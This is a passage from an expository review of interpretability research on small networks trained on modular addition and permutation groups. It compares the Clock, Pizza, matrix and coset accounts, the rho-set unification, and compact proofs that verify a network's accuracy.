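McCracken and colleagues use breadth-first search to illustrate how different circuits could share an algorithm. Breadth-first search explores a set of linked points by visiting all the neighbours of the starting point, then all the neighbours of those, and so on. One programmer may implement it with a linked list and another with a queue, and the compiled programs can look very different even though they perform the same algorithm. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of coding the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

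Breadth-first search has a strict definition, however, since a program that visits the points in the wrong order is a different algorithm. The definition of an approximate coset is much looser. The wave of frequency 11 modulo 67 is positive on 33 of the 67 numbers, and all 33 count as one approximate coset. The definition even allows runs that cover the whole group. The researchers prove that simple neurons activate only on approximate cosets, but they acknowledge in an appendix that every sinusoidal function satisfies this theorem. So once someone has shown that the neurons compute waves, describing them in terms of cosets adds no further test.

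Showing that the neurons compute waves is still a substantial result. McCracken and colleagues trained networks at many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, with ten seeds for each, and replaced the neurons' preactivations with fitted waves. A network that looked up its answers in a table would have failed this test. In networks without attention, accuracy stayed at 100% over a large part of the settings when sums of waves in a and waves in b replaced the preactivations in every layer. In transformers this worked well for the first layer, but later layers also needed waves in a + b.

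Networks that added modulo 66 preferred frequencies that give exact cosets, and the researchers count this as strong support for their algorithm. Across 100,000 seeds, networks that added modulo 91 showed no such preference. The researchers also count this as support, because it suggests that exact and approximate cosets work alike. The abstract algorithm is compatible with both results, so it predicts neither.

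McCracken and colleagues also claim to explain why some runs had no circles. In a network that adds modulo 91, they plotted the strongest directions of the embedding two at a time. Two directions with the same frequency gave a circle, and two with different frequencies gave a Lissajous curve. This accounts for the looping curves that Zhong and colleagues saw, but not for the roughly two thirds of one-layer runs that failed the test for circles, because that test scores each direction separately. A direction that follows one clean wave passes, whatever the frequency of its neighbour. The failed runs must have had directions that mixed several waves or followed none.

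In an appendix, McCracken and colleagues place their shared solution at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level, which concerns the problem a system solves. Zhong and colleagues' claim is about Marr's algorithmic level, which concerns how the system solves that problem. Both groups could therefore be right, and if the first paper were the only one, the catalog would keep the Clock and the Pizza as separate entries under a common heading.

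### Discs and doughnuts

In the second paper, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) challenge the catalog entries themselves. They compare four architectures that add modulo 59. Two are Zhong and colleagues' transformers, one with constant attention and one with ordinary attention. The other two have no attention. One adds the two embeddings before the hidden layer, and the other concatenates them.

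Write θ_a for wa and θ_b for wb. A simple neuron then has the preactivation

cos(θ_a + φ_L) + cos(θ_b + φ_R),

where φ_L and φ_R are its two phases. Take all the neurons with one frequency and write their preactivations in a table, with a row for each of the 3,481 input pairs and a column for each neuron. The rank of this table is the number of quantities one must know about a pair to work out its whole row.

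Suppose that the two phases are equal within each neuron, so that both are φ. The addition formula for the cosine gives

cos(θ_a + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ) = (cos θ_a + cos θ_b) cos φ − (sin θ_a + sin θ_b) sin φ.

The neurons differ only in φ, so each row depends on just two quantities, cos θ_a + cos θ_b and sin θ_a + sin θ_b, and the rank is 2. These quantities are the coordinates of the sum of two points on a circle, which is twice the Pizza's midpoint. As a and b vary, these sums spread over a disc.

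If the two phases vary independently, the same formula gives

cos φ_L cos θ_a − sin φ_L sin θ_a + cos φ_R cos θ_b − sin φ_R sin θ_b.

Now a row depends on four quantities, cos θ_a, sin θ_a, cos θ_b and sin θ_b, and the rank is 4. The first two give a point on a circle for a, and the last two give a point on a circle for b. All pairs of such points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, in four-dimensional space.

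Every pair of inputs has its own place on the torus. Adding the two points flattens the torus into the disc and loses information, because all pairs of opposite numbers land on the disc's centre.

A Clock would produce neither shape. After attention, it should hold the point at the summed angle, which requires multiplying waves in a by waves in b, whereas a simple neuron only adds them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is "theoretically plausible" but "does not occur naturally in practice". If so, it loses the grade "observed" and keeps only "correct on paper" and perhaps "expressible", since attention can multiply. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) gives a similar warning about waves in general, separating the fact that they can represent modular addition from the question of why training finds them.

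The phases don't help rule out the Clock, because no choice of phases turns a sum into a product. Ruling it out therefore depends entirely on how well the simple-neuron form fits transformers with ordinary attention.

### Models A and B, reopened

The best evidence for that fit comes from Zhong and colleagues' Models A and B, the two networks that started the discussion. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded both and examined a cluster of neurons with a common frequency in each, 17 in Model A and 21 in Model B. In both clusters, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in the preactivations, and the points formed a disc. In a network that received the embeddings side by side, four directions each accounted for about 25% of the variance, as a torus requires.

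This result is a problem for the original account because Model B is the standard example of a Clock. If a neuron's phases differ by an angle δ, a share sin²(δ/2) of its variance falls outside the disc. In Model B's cluster, the phases can therefore typically differ by no more than about 11°, and products can make up no more than 1% of the variance.

The researchers then looked for the same pattern in many networks. For each neuron, they recorded the pair of inputs that makes it respond most strongly. If the phases are equal, this pair lies on the line a = b. Most neurons peaked on or near this line in both transformers and in the network that adds its embeddings, but the peaks were widely scattered in the network that places its embeddings side by side.

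They compared the architectures using the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the distance between two distributions and is zero only if the distributions are identical. The distance between the two transformers was 0.0237 for the strongest responses and 0.0181 for each neuron's centre of activation, though a table in the appendix lists 0.0338 and 0.0210 for these comparisons. Distances to the side-by-side network ranged from 0.17 to 0.29.

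The distances between the transformers are small but statistically significant, with a p-value that rounds to zero for the strongest responses and is 0.0084 for the centres. The distributions therefore differ, as expected for two architectures, but the test cannot show whether the difference matters to the computation.

The number of networks is also uncertain. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report 703 networks across the four architectures in the main text, but 703 for each architecture, or 2,812 in all, in two appendices. The larger number fits better with their references to thousands of networks.

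The phase statistics are weaker evidence against the Clock than Model B's disc is. To read off the phases, the researchers assume that the neurons are simple. But a neuron that adds a matching wave in a + b to its two ordinary waves also peaks on the line a = b, however strong the extra wave is. An appendix reports some such neurons in the first layer of transformers with ordinary attention, and describes attention there as a weak nonlinearity. The claim that the Clock does not occur naturally would be safer as a claim that multiplication in attention contributes little to the computation.

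Comparing architectures poses another difficulty. Zhong and colleagues had already found a Pizza in a network with full attention. If many such networks are Pizzas, the two architectures will have similar averages even if some networks are genuine Clocks. The reanalysis of Model B avoids this problem because Zhong and colleagues had classified that particular network.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also computed Betti numbers for networks with one, two or three layers, using 100 seeds per model. Betti numbers count a shape's connected pieces, its loops and the hollow spaces it encloses, in that order. They are (1, 0, 0) for a disc, (1, 1, 0) for a circle and (1, 2, 1) for a torus. The first layer mostly formed a disc in both transformers and in the network that adds its embeddings, and mostly a torus in the side-by-side network. Later layers formed discs or circles, and the two transformers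 had nearly identical results throughout.

The agreement in the logits is not very informative, since the answers to modular addition themselves lie on a circle. The method is also poor at detecting small holes. When the researchers checked discs in the logits by hand, every one was a circle whose hole the method had missed.

### The logits still differ

Zhong and colleagues defined the Pizza by its logits, not by the shape of its first layer, and simple neurons can produce the logit pattern of either the Clock or the Pizza.

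Suppose a cluster contains many simple neurons with evenly spread phases, whose output weights favour s + t as before. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the logits are proportional to the Pizza's formula. If the phases are independent, the factor for the distance between a and b averages out, which leaves the Clock's formula. A network with a torus in its first layer can therefore have the Clock's logits without using attention to multiply.

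This would explain the side-by-side networks with Clock-like logits that Zhong and colleagues left for later work. It also fits the results of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, who recomputed the two older metrics, gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance, and found that the two architectures without attention lay at nearly opposite extremes on both. They conclude that the metrics detect whether the phases are equal.

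The transformers are harder to reconcile with this account. The researchers computed gradient symmetricity over all 205,379 combinations of a, b and c, and the two transformers overlapped on both metrics. But the discrepancy between them was 0.775 for gradient symmetricity, which their table lists as a very strong difference, and 0.208 for distance irrelevance. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the two are very close under all metrics.

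In the same appendix, they state that the transformers are far from vector addition. But in the main text, they present the transformers as nearly the same as the network that adds its embeddings, and describe the transformers' first layers as vector-addition discs. Both statements can be true only if they concern different stages of the computation.

The problem also appears within a single network, Model B. Its distance irrelevance of 0.85 means that the difference a − b accounts for at most 28% of the variance in its correct logits. If its first layer is a disc and its neurons have no bias terms (constants added to the preactivation), then halving a point's distance from the centre halves every neuron's output, and each circle's logits are multiplied by the Pizza's full factor. The disc is then compatible with the older measurement only if the rest of the network evens out this factor,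 for instance because input pairs that get small logits from one circle get larger ones from another.

### How many entries the catalog has

Papers from 2026 disagree on how many mechanisms there are. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* still treats the Clock and the Pizza as distinct solutions that different architectures learn. *The Discrete-Log Clock* lists them as two algorithms but, a few lines later, credits McCracken and colleagues with unifying all known ones. *Grokking Can Be Steered* summarizes several earlier studies as one computation. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* describes two-layer networks as taking a kind of majority vote among waves.

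Even the McGill group has described its result in two ways. In a workshop abstract, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues find both motifs in both architectures, with Pizza neurons in the first layer and Clock terms in later layers and in the logits. On that description, the Clock does occur naturally, but later in the network.

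It is tempting to say that the number of entries simply rises as the description gets finer. The measurements on Models A and B show something less orderly:

| What two networks must share to count as one entry | Models A and B | A side-by-side network |
|---|---|---|
| Waves whose sum peaks at a + b | Same entry | Same entry as both |
| Shape of the first layer's preactivations | Same entry (disc) | Separate entry (torus) |
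| How far the correct logits depend on a − b | Different entries | Closer to Model B |
| The frequencies themselves | Different entries | Usually different from both |

Model B resembles Model A in the shape of its first layer, but its logits resemble those of the side-by-side network. Neither grouping is a finer version of the other, so the researchers cannot settle the question by agreeing on a level of detail. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues try to unify the networks by proposing that they all learn the same torus or a linear projection of it. But the projection here discards the information that separates pairs of opposite numbers.

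Craver wants the actual mechanism because knowing it lets us predict how a system will behave when somebody changes it. This suggests a way to choose a level of description. A description is fine enough if the networks it groups together respond alike to the changes one cares about. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem is fine enough for estimating how many frequencies a network needs modulo 4,013 (about eight, by the formula above), but not for predicting what happens when somebody deletes part of the embedding. With only the six strongest directions of the embedding left, Model A made mistakes and Model B did not.

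However, that comparison involves only one network on each side, and the two networks also differ in their frequencies. To show that the difference comes from having two mechanisms, researchers would have to repeat the deletion on many networks, matched for the number and strength of their circles, and check whether the disc, the logits or the architecture best predicts the damage. They would also have to decide how much variation to allow within one catalog entry. Formal tests still require that choice. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), thirty networks performed another task perfectly, but at one chosen threshold the smallest circuit had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

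## Permutation groups: two incompatible explanations of the same networks

The researchers who disagree about Models A and B agree that both networks work with waves, but the disagreement about permutations is deeper. Two groups trained networks of the same design to compose permutations of five objects, and each described a complete algorithm for the networks. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks turn permutations into matrices and multiply the matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the experiment and concluded that the networks sort permutations into cosets and, with one trivial exception, multiply no matrices.

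The networks have a single hidden layer of 128 neurons and no attention. Because the order of two permutations matters, each network has separate embeddings for the left permutation a and the right permutation b. A hidden neuron's preactivation is the sum of a left value, which depends only on a, and a right value, which depends only on b. The two explanations differ on what these values encode. Both research teams trained their S5 networks on 40% of the 14,400 pairs, for 250,000 passes through the data.

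### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai and colleagues got the core idea of their algorithm from Sam Marks, after a conversation at a party. They call it group composition via representations. Given an irreducible representation ρ, the network

1. looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b),
2. multiplies them, which gives ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab),
3. gives each answer c the score tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)), where tr is the trace and c⁻¹ is the inverse of c.

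The trace of such a matrix can't exceed its number of rows, and it reaches that number only if the matrix is the identity. The matrix is the identity when c = ab, so the right answer always gets the top score. If every permutation has a different matrix, no wrong answer can tie with the right one. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the algorithm becomes the Clock.

The "standard" representation was the most important one in their main network. A permutation of five objects can be written as a 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones, in which the ones mark where each object goes. The trace of this matrix is the number of objects that stay in place. Splitting off the trivial representation leaves the standard representation, a 4 × 4 matrix whose trace is lower by one. The score of c is therefore the number of objects that c and ab put in the same place, minus one. The right answer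 scores 4, an answer with two objects swapped scores 2, and an answer with every object in the wrong place scores −1.

### The evidence for matrices

Chughtai and colleagues first checked the logits, which they could do without looking inside the network. Over all pairs and answers, the logits had a correlation of 0.767 with the traces of the standard representation, 0.509 with those of the sign representation, and zero with all the others. A mixture of the two explained 84.8% of the variance. Replacing the logits with this mixture reduced the loss by 70%, so the unexplained part was not improving the network's performance.

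The weights provided evidence for the same two representations. An embedding of 120 permutations can vary in 120 independent directions, but these embeddings used only 17. Sixteen correspond to the entries of the standard representation's 4 × 4 matrices and one to the sign. The output weights also lay mostly in these directions, with about 6% outside them. The researchers concluded that the embeddings are lookup tables for ρ(a) and ρ(b), and that the output weights are a lookup table for ρ(c⁻¹).

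In the hidden layer, 119 neurons worked with the standard representation, seven worked with the sign representation, and two were never active. The product matrix ρ(ab) accounted for only 11.3% of the variance of the standard-representation neurons, the separate matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) for 76.7%, and the rest was unexplained. But the researchers could turn the product part into the matrices ρ(ab) by changing coordinates, with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸.

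They also removed the standard representation's product directions, which account for the 11.3%, from the hidden layer. This raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than the loss of about 4.79 from giving all 120 answers the same probability. Removing the directions for ρ(a) and ρ(b) made no difference.

However, the main network's logits fit unusually well. Across four S5 networks of this design, the traces explained 39% to 85% of the variance. Chughtai and colleagues think the shortfall occurs because ReLUs can only approximate the multiplication, which leaves other terms in the logits.

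They could show how the multiplication works only for the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers. If s and t are the signs of a and b, each +1 or −1, then

ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) − ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(t − s) = 2st.

Their published formula has only plus signs, which would make the sum the same for every pair, but the network's output weights supply the minus signs. For larger matrices, they suggested a similar formula for multiplying entries that are 0, 1 or −1. This formula subtracts 1 inside every ReLU, but their network's hidden layer has no bias term to supply that constant, and they did not find the formula in the weights. They had good evidence that the hidden layer contains the product of the two matrices, but not that the network multiplies the matrices to get it.

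### Six possible circuits

Chughtai and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven groups, with four seeds each, for networks with and without attention. The networks all used the same general method, but the representations they used varied from network to network.

S5 has six representations besides the trivial one, each giving a possible circuit, and a network can use several at once. Across 50 seeds, the sign and standard representations were the most common. The other four-row representation and the two five-row ones appeared less often, and the six-row one never appeared. Most networks used two representations, but some used more. The results contradicted the researchers' expectations that networks would prefer representations with few rows and would learn the two four-row ones equally often.

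They see this as a model for interpretability in general. Researchers may not be able to predict which circuits a particular network will learn, but by studying many networks they could draw up a "periodic table" of the possible ones. For S5, they believed they had listed every possible solution. In the terms used here, this list is a catalog with six entries, and it can be complete only if the networks use the algorithm the entries come from.

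### Sorting into cosets

Stander and colleagues also began with representations and saw the weights concentrate on a few of them. They changed their approach after plotting the left values of a single neuron. These values were nearly constant within each of the six cosets of a 20-element subgroup, although they could have been different for each of the 120 permutations.

Chughtai and colleagues came close to the same discovery. When they plotted their embeddings in two dimensions, the permutations formed clusters that matched the cosets of a 12-element subgroup, and other runs gave different subgroups. Because the plotting method is itself partly random, they found it hard to tell whether the clusters meant anything.

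To check for cosets systematically, Stander and colleagues added up the variance of a neuron's values within each coset of a subgroup and divided the total by the neuron's overall variance. This ratio is zero if the values are constant on every coset. For the neuron they had plotted, it fell from 2.96 after 100,000 training steps to less than 10⁻⁵ after 130,000. They then trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the permutations of six objects, and calculated the ratio for every neuron with each of the 156 subgroups of S5 or the 1,455 of S6. The lowest ratio was below 1 for over 99.2% of the neurons, and below 10⁻⁶ for most of those.

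The simplest coset neuron separates even permutations from odd ones. Its left value is 1 if a is even and −1 if a is odd, and its right value is −1 if b is even and 1 if b is odd. If a and b are both even or both odd, the two values cancel. If a is even and b is odd, the sum is 2 and the neuron is active. If a is odd and b is even, the sum is −2, which the ReLU sets to zero. (The text of the paper mixes up the last two cases, but its formula is right.) So an active neuron means that the product is odd. An inactive neuron doesn't determine whether the product is even or odd, because the product is even in two of the three remaining cases and odd in the third. A second neuron with the signs reversed is active in that third case.

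These neurons are a trivial exception to the disagreement between the two accounts, since keeping track of even and odd is the same as multiplying +1s and −1s.

The subgroup of even permutations, whose other coset is the odd permutations, is easy to handle because the cosets of a and b determine the coset of their product. No other useful subgroup of S5 has this property. Stander and colleagues found that, for these other subgroups, the networks use one subgroup for the left permutation and a related one for the right.

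Take a neuron that uses H1, the subgroup that leaves the first object in place, on the left, and H5, which leaves the fifth object in place, on the right. Stander and colleagues carry out the right permutation first. The neuron's values are then:

| Place | Left value, if a moves the object in this place to the first place | Right value, if b puts the fifth object in this place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
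| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

Suppose b puts the fifth object in the second place, and a then moves whatever is in the second place to the first. The fifth object ends up first, and the left value of 2 and the right value of −2 cancel. If a instead fills the first place from the fourth, the left value is −2, the sum is −4, and a different object ends up first. The values cancel only if a fills the first place from wherever b put the fifth object. A sum of zero therefore means that the product is one of the 24 permutations that put the fifth object first. These permutations form a coset shared by H1 and H5.

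The ReLU loses some of this information. Of the 25 combinations of left and right values, five cancel, ten have a positive sum, and ten have a negative sum, which the ReLU also turns into zero. A partner neuron with reversed signs can again make up for the loss, because the two neurons' outputs add up to the absolute value of the sum, which is zero only for products in the shared coset.

When either neuron is active, the fifth object cannot be in first place, and the output weights favour the answers outside the shared coset. Together, neurons for all 25 pairs of an object and a place can rule out every answer except the right one. Other subgroups can be used in the same way, and many networks used a mixture, sometimes with only one or two neurons for a particular subgroup.

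### Breaking the networks on purpose

Stander and colleagues tested whether the networks depend on the coset neurons by removing the other neurons, those whose result was 1 or more for every subgroup. Accuracy did not change in 126 of the 128 S5 networks, and it fell to 99% and 98% in the other two. But this test removed less than 1% of all neurons, or about one per network. Stricter cut-offs are more informative. A cut-off of 10⁻⁵ removed 24 of the median network's 128 neurons, and one of 10⁻⁷ removed 42. Median accuracy was still 100% in both cases, although many networks failed at 10⁻⁷.

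They then changed the networks in ways chosen to test particular features of the coset circuit. These are the averages over 128 S5 networks:

| Change | Mean accuracy | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Left and right embeddings swapped | 1% | 4.76 |
| Sign of the left values flipped | 0% | 22.39 |
| Sign of the right values flipped | 0% | 22.36 |
| Both signs flipped | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
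| Absolute value in place of ReLU | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Noise with mean 0 and variance 0.1 | 99.99% | 2.96 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Noise with mean 0 and variance 1 | 97.8% | 0.0017 |
| Noise with mean 1 and variance 1 | 88% | 0.029 |
| Noise with mean −1 and variance 1 | 98% | 0.0021 |

All of these results fit the coset account. If one sign is flipped, the wrong pairs of values cancel. If both are flipped, the right pairs still do. An absolute value does the work of two partner neurons at once, so it should suit a coset circuit better than a ReLU. (The text of the paper puts the new loss at half the old one, but by the table it is about five million times lower.)

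Most of the results fit matrix multiplication just as well. Flipping both signs turns ρ(a)ρ(b) into (−ρ(a))(−ρ(b)), which is the same matrix. Flipping one sign negates every score, so the right answer goes from the highest score to the lowest. That would produce the table's accuracy of 0% and a loss far above the 4.79 of uniform guessing. The swapped embeddings don't distinguish the two explanations either, because a network with two embeddings can store ρ(a) and ρ(b) in different coordinates. The noise results fit too, because any ReLU lets through more of a positive shift than of a negative one.

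Stander and colleagues consider the absolute value a special case. They call the fall in loss a very strange property that matrix multiplication does not predict. But a ReLU is half a linear function and half an absolute value:

ReLU(x) = ½x + ½|x|.

The linear half only adds a term that depends on a to one that depends on b. It cannot favour the right answers overall, for the same reason that a network cannot add modulo 59 without its ReLU. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value removes the linear half and doubles the other. If the network relies on the absolute-value half, this roughly doubles the right answer's lead over the others, which roughly squares a small loss. Squaring 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ gives about 4 × 10⁻¹², which is most of the way down to the loss in the table.

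We should therefore expect the improvement from any network of this design that relies on absolute values, with or without cosets. Chughtai and colleagues' formula for multiplying signs is a difference of two absolute values, |s + t| − |s − t|. They had also found that the directions for ρ(a) and ρ(b), which contain the linear half, did not help their network. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later made the same changes to a network that the coset account cannot fit, and got results in the same direction.

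### Evidence that fits both accounts

Chughtai and colleagues' evidence is open to the same objection. Stander and colleagues argue that the logits follow the traces because the network in effect counts the cosets that contain both ab and c. For the cosets in the example, this count is the number of objects that ab and c put in the same place, which is one more than the trace of the standard representation. If each coset that the network rules out lowers an answer's logit by the same amount, a coset circuit produces exactly the logits that matrix multiplication would. They prove a more general version for other subgroups whose cosets involve only one representation besides the trivial one.

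The matrices that Chughtai and colleagues recovered from the hidden layer can be explained in a similar way. The permutation ab can be written as a 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones, where each entry shows whether ab puts a particular object in a particular place, such as the fifth object in the first place. If a hidden layer computes all 25 entries, a change of coordinates then gives the standard representation. Finding ρ(ab) in the hidden layer therefore does not show that the network computed it by multiplying ρ(a) by ρ(b).

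Deleting parts of the network could not settle the matter either. Each team found that the network needed the parts that mattered in its own explanation and could do without the rest. But in these networks, the neurons that fit the coset explanation also fit the representation explanation, so both teams were largely keeping the same neurons.

Stander and colleagues failed to replicate two of the four findings. Apart from the sign representation, they found no evidence that the embeddings are lookup tables for matrices, or that the hidden layer multiplies matrices. They agreed that the weights concentrate on particular representations, so they don't dispute the basic measurements. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a network containing a matrix. Chughtai and colleagues accepted any set of directions from which they could reconstruct the matrix, while Stander and colleagues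 wanted to see the matrix in the weights themselves.

### Evidence that fits only one

The best evidence for the coset account is the observation that prompted it. In nearly all of the neurons in 228 networks, the left values fell into a few groups that matched the cosets of a subgroup, and in most of these neurons the match was almost perfect. The matrix algorithm does not require this pattern. If a neuron's left value is an arbitrary combination of the 16 entries of ρ(a), it will usually differ from one permutation to the next.

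The output weights had an average correlation of 0.814 among neurons that respond to the same coset, but −0.002 among neurons whose subgroups are merely of the same type, such as H1 and H2. Stander and colleagues take the second figure as evidence against the matrix account, because neurons of this second kind often share a representation. But different entries of an irreducible representation are uncorrelated too, so a matrix algorithm could also produce a figure near zero, and only the high correlation within cosets favours their account.

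One finding counts against the coset account. Most subgroups of S5 involve several representations. For instance, a function that marks the members of one 10-element subgroup draws equally on the two five-row representations. One would expect the neurons for this subgroup to do the same, but they concentrated on one or the other, depending on the run. Stander and colleagues point out that the two versions would be different circuits under the matrix account, even though they behave identically. They also admit that they cannot explain why a coset circuit always concentrates on a single representation. Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm gives a reason to expect this, because each of its circuits belongs to one representation.

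So each account predicts a regularity that the other doesn't explain. The coset account describes in more detail what individual neurons do, including the step that Chughtai and colleagues could not work out for larger matrices. It is therefore the better supported description of the hidden layer, but it is still incomplete.

Both algorithms would solve the task, so perfect accuracy could not distinguish them, just as it could not distinguish the Clock from the Pizza. A high correlation with the predicted logits could not distinguish them either, because the two algorithms predict nearly the same logits. Chughtai and colleagues had carefully tested whether the rest of the network mattered, but they had not tested their algorithm against a rival. Researchers could look for evidence that distinguishes the two algorithms only after someone had thought of the second.

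The two accounts also produce different catalogs. For S5, the entries are six representations under the matrix account and subgroups under the coset account. S5 has 156 subgroups, although many are of the same type and only some appeared in the networks. A network with neurons for two subgroups that share a representation would count as using one circuit under the matrix account and two under the coset account.

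Chughtai and his co-authors do not appear to have published a reply. The disagreement seems to have been friendly, since Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for helpful discussions and Nanda for encouraging them not to worry about offending him. Wu and colleagues later concluded that both groups had identified real properties of single neurons but not how the neurons work together, and proposed an account meant to unify the two explanations.

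## Proofs of accuracy as a test of an explanation

Wu and colleagues tested their unifying account of the S5 networks by checking whether it let them prove that most of a network's answers are right without trying every input. Researchers who understand how a network gets its answers should be able to do this.

### Five vectors and 25 neurons

The new description is based on what Wu and colleagues call a ρ-set, a finite set of vectors that the matrices of an irreducible representation ρ only rearrange among themselves. For the standard representation of S5, the smallest such set has five vectors, evenly spaced on a sphere in four-dimensional space. The matrix of a permutation that moves the second object to the fifth place sends the second vector to the fifth. For S4, the permutations of four objects, the corresponding vectors are the corners of a tetrahedron.

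Each neuron corresponds to a pair of vectors from the set, u and v, and all the neurons in a circuit share another vector, q. For inputs a and b, the neuron's left value is u · ρ(a)q and its right value is −q · ρ(b)v. Its weight to the logit of c is −u · ρ(c)v. A complete circuit has at least one neuron for every pair (u, v), so the five vectors require at least 25 neurons.

The coset neuron described earlier, which is silent when the product puts the fifth object first, has this form. Its u is the first vector and its v is the fifth. The dot products of q with the five vectors, which we call the vectors' heights, are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron's output weight is −4/5 for answers that put the fifth object first and 1/5 for all others.

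Because ρ(a) and ρ(b) only shuffle the vectors, one can relabel the pairs and remove a and b from the ReLU. The circuit's total contribution to the logit of c is then

−Σ (u · ρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)v) · ReLU(q · u − q · v),

where the sum runs over all pairs. The ReLU now contains only the difference in height between u and v. The inputs and the answer enter through a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when c = ab.

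With the five vectors, u · ρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)v is 4/5 if the matrix sends v to u, and −1/5 otherwise. So most pairs add a fifth of their height difference to the score, while the pairs in which the matrix sends v to u subtract four fifths of it. The right answer leaves every vector in place, so the only pairs that could subtract anything are those in which u and v are the same vector, and their height difference is zero. If all the heights differ, a wrong answer moves some vector to a greater height, which lowers the score. With the heights above, the right answer scores 8, and the best wrong answers, which swap two vectors at neighbouring heights, score 6.

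Wu and colleagues prove that the right answer always gets the top score for the standard representation and some others, but not for all. The sign representation has a smaller circuit of two neurons, and the network's output bias removes an unwanted term.

### What the earlier accounts missed

Chughtai and colleagues were right that each neuron combines the matrix entries of a single representation. They did not identify which combinations the neurons use, so the ReLU step remained unexplained. The ρ-sets may also explain why the networks learned the standard representation more often than the other four-row representation, a result that had surprised Chughtai and colleagues. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other, so the complete circuits need 25 and 100 neurons, respectively.

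The order of these set sizes matches how often Chughtai and colleagues saw each of the six representations. The six-row representation needs 20 vectors, and therefore 400 neurons, and it never appeared in networks with 128 neurons. However, one of the five-row representations that did appear needs 12 vectors, and therefore 144 neurons, so a network with 128 neurons can contain only an incomplete circuit for it.

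Stander and colleagues were right about the cosets, which follow from the ρ-sets. All permutations that move u to the same vector form a coset, and the neuron cannot distinguish between them. But their account leaves too much unspecified. Many choices of left and right values cancel on the shared coset, and some of them nearly cancel elsewhere, so a network using them could not exclude anything. Stander and colleagues also say little about the output weights except that they are lower on the coset, and they leave out the bias.

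Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's left or right values have the ρ-set form exactly when they fit both earlier descriptions, meaning that they use a single representation and are constant on cosets. The new account therefore adds nothing about one side of a single neuron, only relations between the parts, such as the shared vector q and the presence of every pair. If this account is correct, the matrix and coset algorithms merge into one entry in the catalog, with a variant for each representation and ρ-set.

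### From an explanation to a guarantee

Jason Gross, who co-wrote this work, led the project that introduced compact proofs. A compact proof uses an explanation of a network to guarantee its accuracy with less computation than trying every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) developed the method on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network does this by attending much more to larger numbers and copying whatever it attends to.

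There are about 16.8 million possible inputs. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies, which used this explanation to different degrees. Four of them show the trade-off:

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
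| The same without one algebraic trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Shorter proofs required more understanding of the network and gave weaker guarantees of its accuracy. Among proofs of equal length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

For S5, Wu and colleagues wrote a program called a verifier. It receives the network's weights and an explanation that labels each neuron with its representation and vectors, and it proceeds as follows:

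1. It builds an idealized network whose weights follow the ρ-set formulas exactly.
2. It computes the idealized network's margin, which is the lead of the right answer's logit over the highest wrong one. This lead is the same for all 14,400 input pairs, because the logits depend only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, so one run of the idealized network is enough.
3. For each input pair, it computes a limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealized ones in the harmful direction.
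4. It counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit. Their share of all pairs is the guaranteed accuracy.

As an invented example, suppose the idealized network gives the right answer a logit of 10 and no wrong answer more than 4, a margin of 6. For one input pair, the verifier finds that the right answer's logit is at most 1.5 lower in the real network than in the idealized network, and that no wrong answer's logit is more than 3 higher. The right answer then gets at least 8.5 and every wrong answer at most 7, so the real network must be correct. If wrong answers could be up to 5 higher, one might reach 9, so the verifier would not count this pair even if the network answers it correctly.

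A verifier must never return more than the true accuracy, even if the explanation is false. Otherwise the explanation "the network is always right" would be enough to guarantee perfect accuracy. The verifier therefore uses the explanation only to build the idealized network, and uses the real weights to measure how far that network is from the real one. A false explanation produces an idealized network that is far from the real one or has a poor margin, which lowers the guarantee. Wu and colleagues ran their automatic labelling several times per network and kept the labels with the best result, which is harmless because no labels can raise the guarantee above the true accuracy.

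Most of the reduction in computation comes from the third step. Trying every input means computing 120 logits for each pair, with a contribution from each of the 128 neurons. The verifier instead bounds all 120 errors at once, using the overall size of the differences in the hidden layer and in the output weights. In principle, this reduces the computation by a factor that grows with the size of the group. For S5, the check took 0.75 seconds instead of 2.20, but these times do not include finding the explanation.

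### A hundred networks

The verifier guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks trained on S5. The average guarantee was 50.4%, while the true average accuracy was 100%. Most guarantees were either close to 100% or zero.

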